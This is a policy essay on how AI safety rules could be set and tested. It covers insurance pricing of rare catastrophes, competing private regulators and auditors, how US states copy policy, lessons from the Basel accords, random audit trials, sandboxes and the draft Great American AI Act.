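An insurer sets a premium by adding up its expected claims, its running costs and a charge for the capital it holds in case a claim arrives. Expected claims make up most of the price of car insurance, but very little of the price of cover against a rare catastrophe.

Suppose an insurer promises to pay $1 billion if a disaster happens, and the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year. Its expected claims are $1 million a year. If it holds the whole $1 billion in reserve, and investors want an extra 6 percent a year for putting it at risk, the capital costs $60 million a year. Ignoring running costs, the annual premium is $61 million. A safety rule that halved the risk would cut the premium by $500,000, or less than 1 percent. If the insurer used the same capital to back ten unrelated risks, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, it would charge about $7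 million, and the rule would cut that by 7 percent. The premium falls when the risk falls, but a rise in the return investors want could easily hide the change.

The insurer also needs a basis for its 0.1 percent estimate. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, could use its own claims. Hundreds of American boilers exploded each year in the late nineteenth century, so the company could inspect boilers, see which ones burst anyway and correct its standards. This is the best historical case for insurers as regulators, and it depended on frequent accidents with visible causes.

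Hurricanes are rare enough that recent claims can be a poor guide to future losses. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion in 1992 and bankrupted several that had set their prices from recent claims. Since then, insurers have relied on computer models that simulate thousands of years of storms, far more than the historical record covers. Meteorologists can still check parts of these models, such as wind speeds, against real storms every year.

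Nuclear insurers have even fewer claims to work with, so they rely heavily on engineering inspections and plant records. Their largest American claim, from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, came to about $71 million. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at anyone's plant, up to about $158 million per reactor, which gives them a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island they set up an institute that inspects and rates every plant, and the mutual that insures their property uses those ratings to help set premiums. Liability insurance and the owners' contributions would together pay about $16 billion, while Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly $190 billion.

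Terrorism is probably the closest comparison with AI misuse, because attackers adapt in both cases. After September 11, 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring insurers to offer cover and promising to share very large losses. Terrorism models depend heavily on experts' judgement about what attackers want and can do. The federal scheme paid nothing in its first two decades, and insurers had almost no losses against which to check the models.

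Even if an AI insurer tested its clients' models, its premium would be an expert's estimate. That estimate would have some value, because an underwriter who ignores a warning sign puts her company's capital at risk. But a legislator who used premiums to compare safety rules would mostly be comparing the insurers' assumptions about those rules. If insurers assumed that audits cut the risk by a fifth, premiums would fall when audits began, whether or not the audits worked.

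Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes an arrangement similar to the nuclear industry's, in which developers would own a mutual insurer that enforced standards, reviewed incidents and pooled safety research. Dattani co-founded the company where Trout works. Shared liability could also increase the amount of damages that could be paid. If five developers worth $1 trillion each had to pay whatever one of them couldn't, $5 trillion of harm would still cost the careless company's owners $1 trillion, but each rival's owners would lose $1 trillion too. All five would have good reason to inspect one another.

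The disaster would lower the value of all five companies at once, so much of the money wouldn't be there when the victims needed it. The members would also write the standards they had to meet, and as rivals they would need an exemption from competition law to agree on how fast to develop their products.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set goals and license private regulators to decide how to meet them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for clients by finding cheaper or better ways to meet the goals. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed. Developers could change regulators without moving, so one country could try several approaches at once.

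*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that opted in would have to meet a private body's safety standards, and in return people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models couldn't sue it. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, and the government could revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for instance by ignoring clients' violations. Ball wants them to oversee whole companies rather than particular models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. The protection would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since no customer asked for it.

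The protection could be worth far more to a developer than the certificate costs. If half the trillion-dollar company's expected loss came from customers' misuse, the protection would save its owners up to $500 million a year. Almost any developer would join, and would have little reason to choose a strict certifier over a cheap one. The public gains only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits did. Ball can fairly reply that this threat was already weak for the largest catastrophes, because owners bear at most a fifth of the loss.

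California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, followed Ball's design. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against suits for injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. The yearly audits in Illinois come closer to Hadfield and Clark's design because auditors will compete for the work, but the state sets no safety goal for judging them.

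Hadfield and Clark's market for private regulators depends on the government being able to measure whether each regulator meets its safety goal. It would work well for self-driving cars. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive, so a government could tell within a few years whether one regulator's cars were killing more people than another's. If three private regulators shared five frontier AI developers for ten years without a catastrophe, each would have a record of about 17 developer-years. By the rule of three, each client's yearly risk of catastrophe could still be as high as 18 percent, so the government could not tell the best regulator from the worst.

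Without a measure of safety, private regulators would compete on fees and convenience, which developers can see. American banks that could choose their supervisor got better ratings after switching. Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay to judge their bonds, pose the same danger. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Competition lowered the quality of ratings even though investors could count defaults, which they couldn't do with AI catastrophes.

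Private regulators can let unsafe models through even when they are all honest, if developers can choose which results to show. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in a 2009 model that if issuers can collect several credit ratings and publish only the best, the published ratings will be too high even when every agency reports what it believes. If an honest inspector has an 80 percent chance of catching a dangerous flaw in an AI model, a developer that must use one inspector gets the flawed model through 20 percent of the time. A developer that can try three independent inspectors and show only the best result gets it through 49 percent of the time.

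Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled Hadfield and Clark's market in *Both Eyes Open*. In their model, companies and private regulators gradually copy whatever pays best. *Both Eyes Open* warns against paying regulators only a bounty for catching unsafe companies. Companies learn how thorough each regulator is, so the clients of a thorough one behave well, and it catches nobody and earns nothing. The paper recommends paying every regulator except those that the government finds to have missed unsafe behaviour.

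In an invented example, the government pays a private regulator $10 million a year, and a thorough inspection costs the regulator $3 million. A regulator that inspects thoroughly keeps $7 million, while one that spends nothing on inspection keeps the full $10 million unless the government discovers what it missed. Skipping inspections is more profitable on average unless the government discovers the failures more than 30 percent of the time. To catch them that often, officials would need their own access to developers' logs and models, and enough skill to find what a paid inspector had overlooked.

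## How competition could be arranged so that governments learn from it

Even if Illinois somehow proved that its audits halve the danger from frontier AI, competition would have found a good rule only if other states then copied it. Recent evidence suggests that whether they did would depend heavily on which party governed them.

### Do states copy what works?

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced how 602 state policies spread between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects including education, guns and taxes. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they checked whether the states most similar to it had adopted the policy more often than chance would predict. They measured similarity by distance, population and economy, presidential vote, and which party ran the state government.

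Until 2000, distance was the best predictor of which other states' policies a state would adopt. Since then, party control has been the best predictor. Suppose a state under one-party control has a 5 percent chance of adopting a policy in a given year when other states run by that party have adopted it at the ordinary rate. On estimates for the 2010s, that chance rises to about 9 percent when those states have clearly favoured the policy. Strong support among nearby states raises it only to about 7 percent.

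State decisions about joining Medicaid have become more partisan. When states joined the original programme in the 1960s, their voting patterns did not predict who joined first. After the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the federal government offered to pay the full cost of extending Medicaid to more adults at first, and 90 percent later. Republican-voting states held back, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

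DellaVigna and Kim tested whether party control appears to matter only because voters in Republican and Democratic states want different laws. Adding surveys of voters' opinions to their model hardly changed the effect of party control. They also looked at states where one party had just won the governorship and both houses. Since 1990, such states have become about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that fits the party's leanings, compared with one that doesn't, but there was no such effect before 1990.

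DellaVigna and Kim took the policies whose results economists had already estimated, separated those that worked from those that didn't, and found that party had become a strong predictor of adoption in both groups. For most of the 602 policies, they had no evidence of whether the policy worked, so they can't say how often states copy successful policies. Their main data source doesn't record repeals because states so rarely repeal these laws, and that rarity weakens the idea that competition removes failed rules.

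California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their frontier AI laws. DellaVigna and Kim simulated how a policy that starts in California spreads. Under the 1990s pattern it spreads mostly through the West, but under the 2010s pattern it reaches Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. The AI laws fit the later pattern, although three states are too few to test it.

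Officials can still learn from political opponents when they can see results. In two experiments published in 2017, Daniel Butler, Craig Volden, Adam Dynes and Boris Shor described another city's policy on zoning or home foreclosures to American city officials and offered them a chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against the policy showed less interest, but telling them that it had succeeded, or that officials from their own party had adopted it, reduced this bias. Volden had also found in 2006 that states tended to copy children's health insurance programmes that had lowered the number of uninsured children. A governor can count insured children within a year or two but can't count prevented AI catastrophes, so there would be little evidence of success to show other officials.

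### Who runs the experiments

In the 2016 elections, Republicans won full control of Iowa's government for the first time in nearly two decades. They soon rewrote the state's law on public-sector unions, drawing heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model laws. A network of think tanks supplied policy papers, and the Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a national campaign group, sent mailings and bought advertisements.

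Some legal scholars conclude from cases like this that national interest groups run many of the most important state experiments. State legislators often have small budgets, short sessions and few experts, so they need finished proposals from outside. This helps explain how states pass so many new laws. But a group chooses states where it has political influence, which may not be the states where a trial would teach the most. If it gets the same text passed in five states, the country is testing one rule in five places rather than five different rules. The American and European AI rules have a similar weakness because they share many advisers.

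States also tend to leave experiments to one another, as Rose-Ackerman argued. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) adds that this affects which rules they try. Suppose a successful rule is worth $100 million to each of two states, and an experiment costs $40 million and succeeds half the time. If state A is already experimenting, an experiment by state B raises B's chance of getting a successful rule from 50 to 75 percent. That is worth only $25 million to B, so B waits to copy A's rule if it succeeds. But B's experiment would be worth the same amount to A, so the two states together would gain $50 million from an experiment that costs $40 million.

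State A therefore wants to make its rule hard to copy, so that B has to experiment too. If B's voters dislike paperwork, A can test a rule with more paperwork than even A would prefer. Callander and Harstad show that both states do this in their model, and that the more alike the states are, the more different they make their experiments. The country gets many different rules, but each is less useful to other states than it could have been.

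AI legislators have instead copied one another. Companies benefit from having the same rule everywhere, which gave New York a strong reason to copy California, but the model's basic version leaves out this benefit.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that will later impose one state's rule on everyone. Each state then competes to have its own rule chosen, so it has more reason to experiment and to pick something its neighbours could accept. In a 2015 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Callander defends such federal guidance against the charge that it is a "power grab". A drawback is that one state ends up with a rule it likes less than its own. The remedy also depends on the model's assumption that both states learn whether each experiment succeeded, which doesn't hold for frontier AI. If Congress chose among AI safety rules today, it would pick the rule that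 was easiest to pass or cheapest to follow.

### When everyone follows the same wrong rule

The best argument for keeping several rules is that if all companies follow one rule and it turns out to be wrong, they all fail together. This holds even if nobody knows which rule is best. Roberta Romano, who defends charter competition, makes this argument about the Basel accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses.

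From 1988 the accords required banks to hold capital worth 8 percent of their assets, after adjusting for risk. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, works out what this meant for $1,000 of each kind of asset before the financial crisis:

| Asset worth $1,000 | Capital the bank had to hold |
|---|---|
| Loan to a company | $80 |
| Loan to a homeowner | $40 |
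| Highly rated security backed by many home loans | $16 |
| Government bond | $0 |

With $40 of capital, a bank could therefore make one $1,000 home loan or buy $2,500 of securities backed by home loans. Treating home loans as fairly safe was reasonable when officials drafted the first accord in the 1980s, because lenders gave them mostly to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s lenders were making subprime loans, which many borrowers could repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies gave securities backed by these loans the same high ratings, so banks needed no more capital than before. When house prices fell, banks in many countries held similar securities and tried to sell them at the same time.

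Romano notes that banks held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which the accords didn't cover. She infers that these other investors didn't think the securities were a good investment. This is some evidence for her view, though such firms differ from banks in many other ways. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers also got into trouble, and neither was a commercial bank. She accepts that bankers might have copied one another even without the accords. She makes a stronger case that the mistake was hard to correct, since many countries had to agree to change the standard.

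Basel also set only a minimum, and American regulators added a limit on banks' total borrowing, however safe their assets seemed. Romano cites an account in which European banks without such a limit had borrowed more heavily before the crisis and came out of it in worse condition. Regulators could therefore learn from differences between countries, but only after the crisis. *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (Goodhart and Wagner, 2012) makes a similar complaint about the accord that followed, because the largest banks had come to resemble one another.

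California, New York and Illinois may already share two mistakes in their AI laws. The first is that all three use the same computing threshold to define a frontier model. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, all three laws will miss them, as the Basel rules missed subprime loans. Europe might catch some of them, because its threshold is lower and it can also name models individually. The second is that California left most near misses out of its list of reportable incidents, and New York and Illinois copied the omission.

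### Why frontier AI may still need one rule

Romano's argument works best when the system can survive the failure of one part. Suppose any safety rule has a 10 percent chance of having a serious hidden flaw. If all companies follow one rule, there is a 10 percent chance that all are exposed. If half follow one rule and half another, and the flaws are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that half are exposed and a 1 percent chance that all are. For banks this is a large improvement, since the healthy half can keep lending and buy assets from the other half.

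Having more than one safety rule could make frontier AI more dangerous. If each rule independently has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, a country with two rules has a 19 percent chance that at least one developer is working under a flawed rule, compared with 10 percent under a single rule. This raises the risk if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe for everyone. If the danger instead depends on how many developers follow the flawed rule, the average risk is the same with one rule or two, and variety helps only if someone finds the flaw in time and moves developers to the better rule.

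The flaw is hard to find because states with different audit rules would still get the same models, and each laboratory would probably follow the strictest rule that applied to it. A single national rule would also give the decision to legislators who answer to everyone in the country who might be hurt, rather than to 4 percent of them.

This is a strong argument against having fifty rules, but it doesn't show that Congress would choose a good rule. Members of Congress also face elections before most of the harm occurs, and large developers can concentrate their lobbying in one place. If Congress passed a weak rule and forbade states to add to it, the mistake would affect every developer, and only foreign countries would remain for comparison. Most practical proposals fall between one rule and fifty.

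### A federal minimum, and where to put it

Congress could set a minimum that every developer must meet and let states add to it. This would meet the condition that whoever picks a rule must bear its results, at least for harm within the country, because no state could attract developers by letting them put people elsewhere in more danger than the minimum allows. A strict state could still make outsiders pay for a costly rule, though, and the minimum would not make it easier to tell whether the stricter rule worked.

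The Clean Air Act limits this cost for cars. California may ask for a federal waiver to set its own emissions standards, and other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own. Car makers therefore face at most two sets of standards, which regulators can compare. The arrangement depends on federal support, and in 2025 Congress cancelled three of California's waivers. It also suits cars better than AI models, because a manufacturer can build two versions of a car and regulators can measure the emissions of each.

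A minimum can even make products less safe if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. The developer acts first, and each can spend money to make the product safer. In an invented example based on their simplest version, the finished product earns $4 million for each point of safety, and the companies share the revenue equally. The cost of adding safety, in millions of dollars, is the square of the points a company adds:

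*profit = 2 × total points − (points the company adds)²*

Without any rule, each company adds one point. The product has two points, and each company earns $3 million.

Now a law requires the second company to sell only products with at least 1.8 points. This lowers the product's safety from two points to 1.8, because the developer now knows that the second company must reach 1.8 points by itself if necessary. The developer adds nothing and earns $3.6 million, half of the $7.2 million in revenue. The second company spends $3.24 million to add all 1.8 points and keeps $0.36 million, which is better than leaving the market.

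Suppose the law instead makes the developer add at least 1.2 points and requires 2.4 points in the finished product. Each company adds 1.2 points and earns $3.36 million, so the product is safer and both companies make more money than without a rule. Neither could have counted on the other to do this voluntarily. Laufer and colleagues write that, in the model, rules on both companies work as a commitment.

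The gain in profits depends on customers paying more for safer products. Customers may well pay more for a safer medical adviser, but few will pay extra to protect strangers from a biological weapon. The warning about weak rules is more useful, particularly for proposals such as Frazier's, which would have Congress regulate the development of frontier models and states regulate their uses. If Congress did little, state rules would cover only the second company.

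Congress could also set a common definition of a reportable incident and name one office to receive the reports. Better incident counts would make results easier to observe, but if every developer were under the same safety rule, the counts still wouldn't show whether another rule would be better.

### Expiry dates

Legislators rarely repeal old laws, so some reformers want each rule to expire unless the legislature renews it. An expiry date helps remove bad rules because legislators must look at each rule again. But how well this works depends on the evidence they have by then. After three years without a catastrophe, supporters could say that the rule had worked and opponents that it had prevented nothing, and the record of five developers would be too short to settle the argument.

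Congress put an expiry date on its 2002 terrorism insurance law and had renewed it four times by 2019, although the scheme had never paid a claim. The renewals may have been wise, but Congress can't have based them on claims data.

Expiry dates also give power to people whose objections have nothing to do with the rule. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency helped hold up the law's long-term renewal. If an AI safety rule expired every few years, opponents could end it just by delaying the renewal vote. The danger is smaller if the law requires legislators to vote on the rule by a certain date but keeps it in force unless they vote to end it.

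### Drawing lots

A government that wants to know whether a rule works can apply it first to companies chosen at random. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and those factories cut their pollution.

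The experiment is directly relevant to Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their auditors. It also shows that such a test needs many participants and an outcome that researchers can measure themselves, as they could with the smoke from hundreds of factories.

Suppose a state with five frontier developers drew lots to decide which two to audit first. There would be only ten possible pairs, so the audited pair would have the best safety results one time in ten by luck alone. Even that result would miss the usual one-in-twenty standard for statistical significance. With ten developers, five of them audited first, there would be 252 possible groups, and the test would be much more convincing.

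A state with five developers could learn more by drawing lots to decide which new models to audit, rather than which developers. Suppose independent testers find serious flaws in 40 percent of unaudited models and 20 percent of audited ones. Researchers would need about 80 models in each group to detect the difference reliably. If each developer released six models a year, the study would take a little over five years. It would probably understate the benefit of audits, because a developer that improved its procedures for an audited model would also use them for its next unaudited one.

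Random trials make it easier to learn from observed results, because they separate a rule's effect from luck and from differences between companies. They don't solve the problem of rare disasters. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted some restrictions on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for about a thousand companies, which it chose by taking every third one from a ranked list. Nothing alarming happened, and in 2007 the commission ended the restrictions for everyone. In 2010, after the financial crisis, it brought back a milder version. The trial gave good evidence about ordinary trading days but not about crashes, because none happened while it was running.

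Legislators may also find it hard to explain why they deliberately left some models unaudited, especially if one of them later hurt somebody. This would be easier to explain when an audit law first takes effect. There may be too few qualified auditors then to check every model at once, and drawing lots is a fair way to decide which models are audited first.

### Supervised trial exemptions

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules for a company for a limited time and watches what happens. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires member countries to set up sandboxes for AI. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations.

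Sandboxes add variety without changing the law for everyone, and the regulator sees more than it would from outside. But companies volunteer, so those that take part may be unusually careful or unusually keen to escape a rule. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the British sandbox. The increase shows what investors thought of the companies, but not whether the relaxed rules hurt any customers.

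*For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (Romano, 2014) proposes a similar scheme for countries. A country could depart from the Basel standards if a panel of experts from other countries approved. The panel would monitor the exemption and end it if it made the global financial system more dangerous. Other countries would therefore have a say over a danger they share, which outsiders do not have under charter competition.

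It also depends on measuring the danger, which Romano herself says is hard. She cites a survey that found 31 different measures of risk to the financial system, and she doubts that any would stay accurate as banks adapted to it. If experts can't measure the danger, they can't reliably tell which exemptions to end. Exemptions from AI safety rules would have the same problem, and a model published under an exemption would keep circulating after it ended. The approach suits rules whose failures are easy to see and reverse, such as the format of a report or the choice between two kinds of audit. Waiving the requirement to protect model weights from theft would be a poor experiment, because nobody can recover a stolen copy.

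### The Great American AI Act

The first federal attempts to limit state AI laws were blunter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's view that only Congress could override these laws. EPIC is right that a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but an agency can sometimes override one if Congress has given it the power.

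On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would use some of the designs above. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office says that for three years, the act would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. A document from Trahan's office, which Roll Call quotes, says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft doesn't distinguish this from preemption.

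In return, the draft would put most of the same duties into federal law. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They would also have to hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Fines could reach $1 million a day, while California's law allows at most $1 million per violation.

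The draft would do the most to reduce exported harm, because Congress would decide for everyone in the country and no state could offer developers a weaker rule on building models. People abroad would still have no say in that decision.

It would also give officials better information. The center would receive every incident report and audit, so one office could compare all the large developers. Auditors would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Illinois requires only the first check. Nobody can yet check an "acceptable level" against the record of catastrophes, but an auditor could at least reject a framework too vague to stop any release.

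Differences between states' rules on development would disappear, and differences between auditors would partly replace them. The center could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. But developers would choose their auditors, and the draft protects auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had checked. Losing a client would therefore hurt an auditor more than missing a danger. The Gujarat experiment suggests that having the center assign the auditors and pay them from fees on developers would be a cheap improvement.

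Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety, is quoted in Roll Call objecting that the draft turns today's floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". For example, the draft gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does, whereas New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If federal law displaced the state deadlines, the most lenient would replace the strictest. But the draft would also require audits everywhere, and so far only Illinois requires them.

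California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive, because it relies on general laws rather than AI laws, and the draft leaves those alone.

The three-year limit applies to the preemption but, according to the summary, not to the developers' duties. If Congress did nothing by the end of the three years, states would regain their power and the federal duties would remain. This avoids the main weakness of an expiry date on a safety rule, which is that a delayed vote can leave developers unregulated. By then officials would have three years of audits and incident reports, but no state with its own frontier rule to compare with the federal one.

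States would keep control over the companies that adapt AI models for particular uses. Laufer's model suggests this would be safe only if the federal duties on developers were strong enough. The draft doesn't set a numerical standard, so a lot would depend on what the center accepted as adequate.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. By September the draft was competing for attention with dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

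Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that differing state laws will survive, but that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and a new one will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If Congress passes a standard in 2027, it will do so before Illinois receives its first audit report.
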